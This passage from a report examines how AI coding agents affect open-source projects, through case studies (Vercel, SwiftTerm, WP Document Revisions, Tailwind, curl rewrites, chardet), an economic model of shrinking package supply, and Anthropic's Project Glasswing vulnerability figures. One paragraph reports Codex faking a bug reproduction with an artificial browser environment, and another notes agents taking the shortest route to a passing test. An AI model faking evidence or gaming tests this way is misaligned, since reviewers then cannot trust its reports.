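Vercel's account also gives no error rate and no costs. The engineers sort the agents' runs into successes, flawed runs (the agent produced the wrong thing), blocked runs (something was missing, such as a password) and manual runs (the team had reserved the task for people), but they don't publish how many fall into each group or how long reviewing takes. Vercel sells the hosting services that the factory runs on, and the account ends by offering readers a ready-made version of the factory. The factory's pull requests are public,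 so an outsider could count how many the team rejected or later reversed, but nobody seems to have published that figure.

### Why maintainers trust their own agents more

Grammel, quoted in *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026), explains why Vercel's agents deserve more trust than an outsider's, even when both run the same AI model. The team knows its agents' instructions and has seen which kinds of bug they fix reliably. A reviewer has no such record to go on with a stranger's agent. This makes sense, though past results may no longer be a good guide after the team changes the model.

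The reviewer also has to be able to trust the agents' evidence. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a video in which Codex appeared to reproduce a bug. The writer tried to reproduce it by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result. Evidence that a person can rerun, like the failing program in Vercel's example, is much safer than a recording or a written summary, but rerunning it takes up some of the time that the factory is supposed to save.

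At Astro, a web framework, the person who reported a bug does part of the checking. Its creator, Fred Schott, told MacManus that for five years issues had arrived faster than the team could handle them, and that agents had reversed this within six months. The agents reproduce the bug and propose a fix, and the user confirms that it works before any maintainer looks at it. Users are well placed to test a fix because they have the set-up in which the bug occurs and want it gone, but they can't judge whether the fix will cause problems for anyone else.

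Smaller projects can use agents for triage without building a factory. Jeremy Miller leads the Critter Stack, a group of libraries for Microsoft's .NET platform. Each morning, a Claude routine summarises activity across the projects, and Miller uses the summary to plan the day's work (Miller, 2026, *A day in the life building a Critter Stack release w/ AI*).

### SwiftTerm: contributions that became usable

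In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of SwiftTerm's pull requests now involve AI. He first saw AI-written fixes in other people's forks, which he browsed to see what users were struggling with. Most of these fixes hid a symptom without fixing its cause. In one fork, somebody had set an agent to fix every open issue, and none of the results was worth merging. De Icaza wrote proper fixes himself, so the forks were useful mainly for showing what users were complaining about.

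Over the past year, the fixes that users send to SwiftTerm have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. Users who would once have filed a bug report and waited until de Icaza had a free evening now send a change that he can work from. He values each one as proof that someone ran into a real problem. curl, by contrast, has had to deal with AI-found bugs that no user had ever encountered. This may be because SwiftTerm's contributors are mostly programmers who use the library in their own software, while curl attracts people who are looking for flaws. De Icaza's view would be harder to hold in a famous project that people want on their CVs.

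Many agents still take the shortest route to a passing test without considering the rest of the library, so de Icaza pays for both Claude and ChatGPT to review a patch before he reads it line by line. Claude's review command starts several agents that look for different kinds of mistake. The reviews regularly find design flaws, changes that would break other people's programs, and violations of terminal standards, some of which he says would take him hours to trace. He passes the findings to the contributor, or fixes the patch himself if the contributor has disappeared.

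De Icaza complains about contributors he calls "promptsplainers", who paste his comments into a chatbot and send back its output. If the comments came from his own review agents, he is carrying messages between two models, and it would probably be quicker to let his agent finish the patch. For these contributors, at least, Ruiz's argument for closing tldraw also applies to SwiftTerm.

De Icaza still supplies the knowledge of how terminals misbehave and decides what belongs in the library. He argues that projects should judge contributors by whether they understand the problem, have tested the fix and can discuss it, not by the tools they used. When he sent Godot a small fix that his team already ran in production, and said that AI had helped, the project rejected it under its rules. His team keeps 60 to 80 such improvements in a private fork, which agents have made easy to maintain. Projects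 that ban AI therefore miss improvements without knowing it, though somebody at Godot would have had to review all of those changes.

The SwiftTerm account is one person's impression, with no figures on review time or on bugs that review missed. De Icaza also accepts that his method is hard to apply where a few maintainers are already overstretched. *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (Wiles, 2026) is less positive. Frank Wiles, who uses AI heavily and sits on the steering council of Django, a popular web framework, thinks well-meaning contributors with agents are overwhelming the maintainers of popular projects.

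### WP Document Revisions: a neglected plugin comes back

Balter wrote WP Document Revisions as a student in 2011. More than 2,000 sites use it, and the UK Ministry of Justice builds its intranet on it. By 2023 he had nearly stopped working on the plugin, and it went 14 months without a release. Both of its releases in 2024 came out because a developer at the Ministry asked for one.

Balter (2026), in *AI made open source fun again*, counts 756 commits in 2026 up to 7 November, the most in any year. His agents made 478 of them. Neil James, the other volunteer, made 138, and everyone else, including automatic update programs, made 140. Balter thinks projects die when catching up is harder than ignoring them, and that agents make catching up easier.

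Balter failed four times before he learned how to work with an agent. He had been dreading a rewrite of the plugin's CoffeeScript, a language that has largely gone out of use. He says he reads every changed line, and that a review now takes minutes instead of an evening. Reading 478 commits would take 40 hours at five minutes each, or 120 hours at fifteen, and a volunteer could manage either over ten months.

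WP Document Revisions' *Changelog* lets readers check what happened after the changes were released, which Vercel's and de Icaza's accounts do not. The last row of this table comes from its notes for version 5.4.0.

| Version | Fault that it repaired |
|---|---|
| 4.0.4 | A security check accepted a missing record as a valid key |
| 4.0.5 | Two crashes caused by values of an unexpected type |
| 4.0.6 | Version 4.0.4 had hidden the description field |
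| 4.0.7 | A crash that stopped the media library from loading |
| 5.1.0 | A crash in the code that handles titles |
| 5.1.1 | A user could make the plugin hand over another document's file |
| 5.1.2 | A legitimate attachment could be lost when the plugin rejected a forged one |
| 5.4.0 | A crash when fetching files, and four functions that had silently failed to load |

Five of the crashes in the table happened because version 3.9.0 added type declarations throughout the plugin's main code. A type declaration states what kind of value a function accepts, such as a whole number. If WordPress passes something else, such as a number stored as text, the page may crash. The changelog doesn't include the name of whoever wrote the declarations, but an agent probably did, because Balter attributes all commits from his account since May 2025 to AI.

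Each declaration would have looked right to someone reading the changed lines. The mistake was in how WordPress calls the code, which those lines don't show. Balter knows WordPress well and read the changes, but the crashes still reached users, the last of them many versions later. The automated browser tests added in the same release didn't catch them either. Reading every change is a weaker safeguard than it sounds when an agent makes the same kind of edit in hundreds of places.

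The revival also made the plugin safer. WP-Firewall's *Mitigating Broken Access Control in Document Revisions* (2026) describes a flaw in versions up to 3.8.1 that let people without an account perform actions reserved for privileged users. The flaw was rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and version 4.0.0 fixed it. It could easily have remained if the plugin had stayed dormant. The changelog doesn't show when the two security faults in the table were introduced, so they may be old or may come from the busy year. WordPress.org's automated security review reported the one in 5.1.1. That review is the closest thing to an independent measure of quality in any of the three projects, and it covers only one flaw.

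### What happens without someone who knows the code

In all three projects, somebody who has known the software for years reads the changes and decides what goes in. The forks de Icaza examined show what older agents produced without such a person. A present-day agent could probably keep an ownerless library compatible with new versions of the software around it. It would have more trouble with reports like those in which Mythos described curl's documented behaviour as vulnerabilities, because judging them requires knowing what the program is meant to do.

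There seems to be no documented case of agents maintaining a widely used package well after it lost all its maintainers. Balter's plugin comes closest, but it was never really abandoned, because James maintained it from 2019 to 2024 and still contributes.

Some companies have deliberately stopped having people write or review code. At StrongDM, a security company, rules set out by co-founder Justin McCarthy forbid both. They also suggest spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, or roughly $250,000 in a working year, which few volunteers could afford. Users of a free library would also have nobody to blame if this went wrong, whereas StrongDM's customers at least know which company is responsible.

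Even ordinary use of agents costs money. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reported in February that Anthropic was offering maintainers its $200-a-month plan free for six months. They needed a project with 5,000 GitHub stars or a million monthly npm downloads, though Anthropic invited others to apply if the ecosystem quietly depended on their software. After six months the plan costs $2,400 a year, and most maintainers in Tidelift's survey earned nothing from maintaining their projects. Maintainers who have grown used to an agent's pace may find it hard to go back to working without one.

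The added code also has to be maintained. Willison quotes the programmer James Shore's argument that doubling output makes sense only if the work of maintaining each piece of code halves, because otherwise the total burden grows. This applies to WP Document Revisions, which gained AI-written summaries, text extraction and email notifications during its revival. It applies less to commits that added tests or replaced outdated code, since those can make later work easier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, holds that AI-written production code should meet a higher standard than human code. Willison quotes his list of what Anthropic uses to achieve this, which includes automated code and security reviews and programs that feed the software odd inputs every day. Many small projects have few such checks, and Cherny warns that without them the code can become a mess that is hard to maintain.

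It isn't clear how long the maintainers' own knowledge will last. Balter and de Icaza learned their projects by writing them, and their agents now benefit from that knowledge. An engineer writing in *Notes from the AI Coding Transition* (2026) describes "understanding less while shipping more". De Icaza runs his review agents on his own changes too, because nobody can remember every past decision in a seven-year-old library. That is sensible, but it means he relies on agents for some of the knowledge he uses to judge their work. None of the three accounts covers enough time to show whether reading changes preserves a maintainer's understanding as well as writing them did.

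Agents that answer bug reports could also make it harder to find the next maintainer. In 2017 James, then a stranger, reported a fault in the plugin's sidebar widget, and he went on to write features that became major releases. An agent could now fix that fault within the hour, and whoever reported it might have no reason to stay.

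## Tailwind CSS: more users, less income

When an agent solves a user's problem, the user no longer has a reason to read the project's documentation or write to its maintainers. Tailwind Labs, a small Canadian company, gives away Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. Until 2026 it made its money by selling website templates and other products to the toolkit's users, and it depended on people reading the documentation.

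### The fall in revenue and the sale to Shopify

On 6 January 2026 the company laid off three of its four engineers. According to PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue*, its founder, Adam Wathan, disclosed the layoffs on GitHub while turning down a pull request that would have made the documentation easier for AI models to read. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced, Wathan said that traffic to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%, although Tailwind was growing faster than ever. He called the documentation "the only way people find out about our commercial products". The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* reported that three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee remained.

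Wathan blamed AI, but the fall in traffic explains only part of the lost revenue. If visitors had kept buying at the same rate, a 40% fall in traffic would have cut revenue by 40%. Revenue fell 80%, so revenue per visit dropped by about two-thirds. The comparison is rough because Wathan gave no starting date for the fall in revenue.

A likely reason is that coding agents can write website templates too, so fewer visitors needed to buy one. This effect of AI would have hurt the company even if every user had kept reading the documentation. Tailwind's pricing made things worse. *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, from Startups for the Rest of Us, introduces an interview in which Wathan discusses the hard lessons of relying on one-time purchases and why he didn't see the slowdown coming. A company with subscribers keeps earning from old customers for a while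 after new ones stop arriving. Tailwind didn't have that income, and after several years many of the users most likely to buy had probably done so.

After the layoffs, several AI companies became sponsors, and the podcast credits the turnaround to a candid episode Wathan had recorded about the company's troubles. Later in 2026 the e-commerce company Shopify agreed to buy Tailwind Labs. According to BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*, the companies did not disclose the terms. Wathan wrote in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the toolkit was being installed more than 110 million times a week. The code stays under the MIT License and the same team maintains it, but the company has closed its paid products to new customers.

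The business has ended, but the free software has so far continued. Shopify builds its own products with Tailwind and evidently gains enough from the toolkit to pay for its upkeep alone, even though its competitors benefit too. This arrangement can overcome the underprovision that free riding causes, but it requires a large user that is willing to pay. The toolkit's future now depends on one company's continued interest instead of thousands of small purchases.

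### A model of how more use can mean less software

Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, set out an economic model of this kind of decline, with Tailwind as one of their examples. Vibe coding, as they use the term, means letting an AI agent choose and combine open-source packages, often without reading their documentation or dealing with their maintainers. A package is a piece of software that its developer has released for others to use. The model works as follows:

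1. A developer pays to build a piece of software without knowing how good it will turn out to be.
2. The developer then learns its quality. Most projects are mediocre and a few are excellent.
3. Releasing the software costs a further amount, τ, which covers packaging, documentation and upkeep. In return the developer receives a reward, π, for each user. The reward can be money, reputation or a better job.
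4. Better packages attract more users. The developer releases the software if the reward from all its users at least covers τ.
5. New developers keep starting projects until the expected gain only just covers the cost of building.

The resulting number of shared packages is *S* = π/(*k*τ), where *k* is a constant that depends on how unequal project quality is and equals 2 at the paper's preferred values. Each user picks one package, so the total reward available to developers is π times the number of users. The weakest released package earns τ and the average one earns 2τ, so the total reward can support only a limited number of packages. If the reward per user halves, so does the number of packages.

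AI enters the model in two ways. It makes every package easier to use, which also helps developers, because they build new software out of existing packages. But people who reach a package through an agent don't read its documentation, report bugs or discover what its maker sells, so the model assumes that they bring the developer nothing. The share of users who go through AI is

*v* = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ),

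where ζ is how productive AI makes the user compared with using the package directly, and θ is how readily users switch between the two. If AI is exactly as good as direct use (ζ = 1), half of the users choose it. The reward per user falls to 1 − *v* of its old value, and the number of packages falls with it.

Suppose AI is 20% more productive than direct use, so that ζ = 1.2, and θ is 3.5, in the middle of the paper's preferred range. Then 1.2^3.5 is about 1.89, and *v* is 1.89/2.89, or about 0.65. Only 35% of users still reward the developers, and only 35% of the packages remain. This agrees with the paper's theorem for the long run, which makes the number of shared packages proportional to 1 − *v*. The theorem's other formulas give the last two columns of this table:

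| AI's productivity (direct use = 1) | Users who go through AI | Shared packages left | Projects started | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31% | 69% | 65% | 85% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 45% | 74% |
| 1.2 | 65% | 35% | 30% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 19% | 15% | 50% |

The last three columns compare each case with a world without AI. Users are worse off as AI improves, even though each freely chooses to use it. They resemble Hardin's herders, because each gains the agent's convenience and loses almost nothing through their own effect on the developers' reward.

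In the model, developers can't tell in advance which projects will be good, so when fewer people start projects, there are fewer good packages as well as fewer weak ones. At ζ = 1.2 the average quality of shared packages falls by only about 5%, but the number of excellent ones falls to 30% of its old level, in line with the number of projects started.

The result reverses if only developers use AI and everyone else still deals with packages directly, because building is cheaper while the reward per user stays the same. With the same share of 65%, developers start about 12% more projects, and both average quality and the benefit to users rise by about 4%. The number of shared packages doesn't change, since it depends only on the reward and the cost of releasing. The extra projects compete for the same users, so a project must be better to be worth releasing, and more software stays unshared.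 Koren and colleagues link this to complaints about AI slop. They regard it as the short-run case, before most users have also turned to agents.

### How much reward the model needs

AI makes software easier to build, which makes up for some loss of reward. Koren and colleagues calculate that developers start fewer projects than they did without AI if the reward per user falls below (1 − *v*)^ω of its old value, where *v* is the share of users who go through AI and ω is about 0.1 when θ is 3. If *v* is 70%, 0.3^0.1 is 0.89, so the reward can fall by only 11%. It falls by 70% if those users bring developers no reward.

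There are two ways to close this gap. People who use a package through AI could bring its developer at least 84% of what direct users bring. Alternatively, sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants or company contracts, could provide at least 84% of the developer's reward. In the paper's judgment, existing funding from companies and foundations is substantial but falls well short of that share in many parts of open source.

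The 84% figure is the amount needed to keep the number of new projects steady, which is a stricter aim than keeping users as well off as before. To meet the looser aim in the same example, the reward per user could fall to (1 − *v*)^(σ/θ) under the model's formulas for users' benefit, where σ, set at 1.5, is how easily users switch between packages. That comes to 0.3^0.5, or about 55%, so AI users would have to bring only about 35% of what direct users bring. Users would be as well off on average because each remaining package is easier to use, but there would be 45% fewer shared packages, and anyone who depended on one of the missing ones could be worse off.

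Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription income with maintainers according to how often agents use their packages, as Spotify pays musicians. The companies' systems already record much of the necessary information. But each company would still prefer its competitors to pay, so the free-rider problem would remain. Payment by use would also give people a reason to inflate the counts by having agents repeatedly install packages that nobody needs.

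### How well the assumptions hold

Koren and colleagues assume that each project has one developer, which is more realistic than it sounds, since many popular packages have a single maintainer. They acknowledge that larger teams would soften the decline, but only slightly. The assumption fits OpenSSL badly, since it has paid staff and income from support contracts. An extension in the paper allows for such income, and the paper's dire conclusion applies to projects that depend entirely on direct contact with users.

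A more doubtful assumption is that AI lowers the cost of building software but doesn't change the cost of releasing and maintaining it. The number of shared packages depends on the ratio of π to τ. If AI cut upkeep to 35% of its former cost, the number of packages in the worked example would not fall. Balter's experience with WP Document Revisions, where reviewing a change went from an evening to minutes, suggests a saving of about that size for some projects. At curl, AI-assisted reports greatly increased the work of upkeep. The paper's forecast is therefore too pessimistic for projects like Balter's and may be too optimistic for projects like curl.

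Contact with users is also not always a reward. Koren and colleagues count bug reports among maintainers' rewards, and de Icaza still welcomes what SwiftTerm's users send him. But curl's maintainers received more contact than ever in 2026 and came close to exhaustion. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on the practice, describes the typical vibe coder in the model as someone who reads neither the generated code nor the packages beneath it, and so files no bug reports. Agents have since made it so easy to file reports and send fixes that many projects now receive too many.

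The paper's numbers are uncertain too. It found no direct estimate of how easily users switch between open-source packages, so it uses one from a study of video games and consoles in the United States between 1994 and 2002. Its estimate of θ is based on experiments with earlier AI assistants. As evidence of rapid adoption, it cites the share of code that AI writes, which doesn't measure the share of users that maintainers lose.

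The best evidence that AI displaces contact is a study the paper cites on Stack Overflow, a public site for programming questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by about 25% relative to similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. People asked fewer questions in public, but the study doesn't measure what maintainers earned. For Tailwind, the paper shows that npm downloads rose while Stack Overflow questions about the toolkit fell. npm also counts installations by automated build systems, so downloads can grow faster than the number of people using a package. Tailwind isn't an independent test of the model, because the model was partly designed to explain cases like it.

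Tailwind's experience after January is more informative, since the paper's first version dates from that month. Tailwind's earnings from contact with its users collapsed, as the model assumes, but the package survived because a company that depended on it stepped in as a buyer. An obscure package, or one that no single company needs much, would be less likely to find one. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that they treat packages as alike except in quality, and that the effects may differ between visible applications and the infrastructure beneath them.

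### Copying a commercial project from its tests

In the model, each new package draws users away from existing ones, and its developer ignores the harm to the developers of those packages. Economists call this business stealing. Coding agents make it easier to take users deliberately by rebuilding a successful package instead of contributing to it.

Vercel maintains Next.js, a free framework for building websites, and earns money by hosting the sites built with it. Next.js prepares a finished site in an undocumented format that suits Vercel's servers, so other hosting companies have had trouble supporting Next.js. In February 2026 an engineering manager at Cloudflare, a competitor, directed AI to rebuild the framework on a more widely used foundation. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the work took more than 800 agent sessions and about $1,100 in AI fees.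 The result, vinext, reproduced 94% of the functions Next.js offers programmers.

Faulkner planned the architecture with Claude for a couple of hours and then gave it one task at a time. The AI wrote the code and its tests, ran them, and tried again if they failed. Other agents reviewed the changes and responded to the comments. Some of the changes were wrong, and Faulkner regularly had to correct the AI. The project worked because Next.js had thorough documentation and thousands of tests, some of which Cloudflare carried over, and the tests served as a specification for the competing project.

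Cloudflare called vinext experimental, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source* pointed out that the customer "running it in production" was using it on a test version of a government website. Vercel's chief executive attacked vinext's security. The article still estimated that AI had made rewriting software about a hundred times cheaper, and it expected the same of maintenance. The estimate for rewriting is plausible for a well-tested project. The expectation for maintenance doesn't follow, because the AI could use tests to check that it had copied Next.js correctly, but a maintainer can't use them to decide which new feature to add or how serious a security report is.

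Companies could respond by keeping their tests private. SQLite, a widely used free database, already does this with its most thorough test suite, which it sells. tldraw's announcement that it would make its tests private turned out to be a joke. The Pragmatic Engineer also expects companies to keep more of their extra features closed-source. Private tests would make copying harder, but outside contributors couldn't run those tests on their changes before submitting them.

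The same article was more hopeful about non-commercial open source, since agents make it easier to keep a fork up to date or translate a project into another language. A volunteer project has no hosting income for a competitor to take, but it can still lose users to a copy, some of whom might have become contributors.

### Two copies of curl

During 2026 at least two developers used agents to rewrite curl in Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C. The developer of the first rewrite, urlx, had earlier used Claude Code and the tests of libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, to produce a replacement for that library. The developer noted on HN Showcase that the curl project had spent four years working on an optional part written in Rust and given up in December 2024. Stenberg had explained that no users were asking for it and hardly any developers were interested.

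The second rewrite appeared in November, and its maker put the cost at $8,600. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) counted 340,000 lines of Rust, up from 185,000 lines of C. He wrote that writing code once had never been the hard part. The agents had trained on curl's code for years and had its documentation and thousands of its tests. During the roughly three weeks the rewrite took, the original project merged just over 200 bug fixes that neither rewrite had, and also fixed a few vulnerabilities.

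Stenberg also argued that Rust would have prevented only 14 (about 17%) of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026. A faithful translation would therefore have kept the other 67. The count doesn't reflect how serious the flaws were, and curl's worst flaw of the year was a memory error. A translation may also add new mistakes, which nobody will find until people use it.

AI could keep the copies current by translating curl's changes, about eleven commits a day. The whole rewrite cost less than five cents per line of C, so the AI fees for this would probably be small. Somebody would still have to check each translation and answer users when the copy behaved differently. The copies would also depend on curl's maintainers to find and judge flaws. If curl's paying customers switched to a copy, curl would lose some of the money that pays for the fixes being copied.

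Rewriting a project threatens it less when its own maintainers do the work. After Anthropic acquired Bun, a program for running JavaScript, Bun's team used up to 64 Claude agents at once to translate 535,496 lines of code into Rust. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents took about two days, with two critical reviews of each commit, and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 hours more. Such a fast translation may contain faults that those checks missed, but Bun's users kept a single project and the maintainers who knew it.

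### The new chardet and its old licence

chardet is a Python library that works out which character encoding a piece of text uses, so that a program can display it properly. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006, basing it on code from Mozilla, and released it under the LGPL, a variant of the GPL whose conditions cover the library itself but not the programs that use it. Licences that, like these two, keep modified versions on the same terms are known as copyleft. Dan Blanchard had maintained chardet for more than a decade and made nearly 700 commits, against 48 by the next most active person, according to ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*. He had wanted a looser licence since at least 2014, because Python's standard library can't include LGPL code.

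In March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the MIT License and described it as a complete rewrite done with Claude. Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because they knew the old code too well for the new version to be independent, and that using "a fancy code generator" made no difference.

The usual way to copy a program's behaviour lawfully is a clean-room rewrite. One team studies the original and describes what it does, and another team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. Copyright protects the code but not the function it performs, so the second team's work belongs to them. Blanchard admitted that there had been no such separation. He argued that the separation is only meant to ensure that the new code doesn't copy the old, and that he could show directly that his didn't.

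*Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) describes how Blanchard produced the new version. He wrote a design, started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, then reviewed and tested every part. JPlag, a tool for detecting copied code, found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the one before it, compared with 80% to 93% between other releases. However, Claude did look at one file from the old project, a list of character sets and their properties, according to the record of the work. It had very probably seen the rest in training.

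A low similarity score is weaker evidence than it appears. Corbet (2026) notes in *The relicensing of chardet* that a translation into another programming language would also score low, yet most people would still call it derived from the original. Derivation depends on whether the new code keeps protected parts of the old. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current version of the LGPL, wrote that nobody had identified any such parts in version 7.0.0, so he saw no basis for requiring the LGPL. His view deserves weight, though he offered it as an informal comment and said that he probably wouldn't have chosen the MIT License himself.

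Ronacher (2026), a Python developer who admits to bias because he too had long wanted chardet under another licence, observed that as code becomes easier to produce, libraries become easier to reimplement from their tests. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) argues that AI rewriting lets anyone put open-source code under any licence, or none. The chardet case has not settled that. No court had ruled on it when these writers discussed it, and Corbet expected conflicting decisions if others tried the same thing. The method also works better for loosening a licence than for tightening one. If AI-written code has no copyright, its maker may be unable to enforce a copyleft licence, whereas someone who wants few restrictions loses little.

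Users gained from the rewrite. According to release notes that a reader quoted under Corbet's article, the new version is about 30 times faster, and its accuracy on the project's tests rose from 88.2% to 98.1%. But Blanchard published it under the old name, so programs that updated routinely could receive entirely new code with a new licence. According to ShiftMag, this was the mistake, and Corbet agrees that a new package under another name would have caused much less fuss. Users could also have decided for themselves whether to trust the new package. They had come to trust Blanchard over a decade, but nobody had yet tested the new code in daily use.

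Copyleft offers some protection against free riding, because companies that distribute improved versions must share their improvements. A company that can have an agent rewrite the library can keep its improvements private. Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's recent Mac computers, has nevertheless moved from the MIT license to the GPL, which is copyleft, as Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reported in November. According to *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), makers of commercial clones had taken unfinished code from the developers' personal copies, published work based on it without credit, and in some cases used AI to rewrite it and hide its origin.

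If the code was copied, leaving out the credit already breached the MIT License. Part of Asahi's difficulty was proving the copying, and the GPL doesn't make a disguised copy easier to detect. It does give the developers a stronger claim against clones whose origin they can show, since the makers must then publish their own changes. The project had chosen the MIT License so that other free operating systems, such as the BSD family, could reuse its work. Those systems generally avoid GPL code, so they will lose access to Asahi's future improvements because of the commercial clones.

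## Project Glasswing: AI companies as bug finders and funders

Shopify kept Tailwind CSS going because it builds its own products with the toolkit. AI companies depend on shared code too, and their models learned to program largely from public repositories. In 2026 they sent maintainers thousands of reports of security flaws and offered them money, free scans and free use of AI models. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April, has published more figures than any comparable effort.

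### A model held back for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. About 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare, were to follow in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

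Anthropic meant Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. It had also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

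The Linux Foundation, which supported the plan, argued in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that maintainers already faced more pull requests, AI-written reports and attacks, and that a wave of newly found flaws on top of these could be catastrophic. Maintainers could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme, though the curl project never got the access it expected.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index (plausible range 3 to 13 months). The index mostly measures exploitation, the skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April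 and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also jumped, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

Being able to exploit flaws helps attackers, but it also helps maintainers check bug reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports were as good as people's and sometimes better (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). When a report included a working attack, an engineer could confirm the flaw at once.

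### 37,966 candidates and 629 fixes

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. After a model finds a possible flaw, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, rates its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Some findings go to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for that. The table compares figures for 22 May with those on the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November. The May figures come from Anthropic's progress report of that date, *Project Glasswing* (2026), and from Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list.

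| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that pace, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years even if no more reports arrived.

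In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: many reports were recent, it could miss fixes that projects released without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason is weaker now. Even if all 629 fixes had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later. Some of the unfixed reports may never need a fix, because the maintainers don't consider them vulnerabilities or the reports were wrong. Maintainers have responded to 71% of the reports, so most have been read.

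Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is probably too low, since only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then had been fixed. Anthropic had been reporting Mythos's findings for a few months at most, so the average leaves out repairs that take longer.

Checking candidate flaws is also a bottleneck. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94% of them, but about 28,000 others had been neither reviewed nor reported. Delay can make a report redundant. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. But hiring more reviewers would mainly send more reports to maintainers who were fixing one for every six or seven they received. Finding flaws no longer limits security, and open-source projects are limited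 most by how quickly they can fix them.

### How serious the flaws are

The confirmed share of 94% means less than it seems to, because it includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that a project is unlikely to fix, for instance because they are outside what it tries to protect against. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Mythos Preview may still judge severity better than earlier models, as Epoch AI had said, but a maintainer who trusted its ratings would treat far too many reports as urgent.

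Garrity, whose employer sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that Anthropic's published records were inconsistent. About five months into the programme, the dashboard counted 421 fixes, while the detailed ledger showed 202. Because of this mismatch, the 629 fixes in November are best read as approximate. Garrity doubted the confirmed share partly because the ledger held more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, but that comparison proves little because maintainers had not yet dealt with most of the reports.

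Glasswing's partners also needed people to check the results. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks found about 30% of findings across the models it used were false alarms, though the rate fell once the models had information about the systems they were searching.

### Fixes come faster where somebody is paid

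Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla employs developers to work on it. In the same weeks, the 281 projects that had received Anthropic's reports fixed a total of 97 flaws. Customers of Claude Security, a commercial tool that scans a company's own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker public model. Anthropic attributed the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The flaws may also have differed in difficulty, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

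Bug reports seem more likely to lead to fixes when they come with a patch. The security firm Trail of Bits offers patches as well as reports for 70 open-source codebases. It lists 2,036 potential bugs reported and 466 fixes merged, with 213 more awaiting a decision. The merged fixes amount to 23% of all reports, about twice Anthropic's share. The comparison is loose, because Trail of Bits also counts ordinary bugs and may work with more willing projects. Someone also still has to review each patch. Curl's maintainers found that one of Anthropic's patches would have created a vulnerability.

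### OSS-Scanner and the other companies' tools

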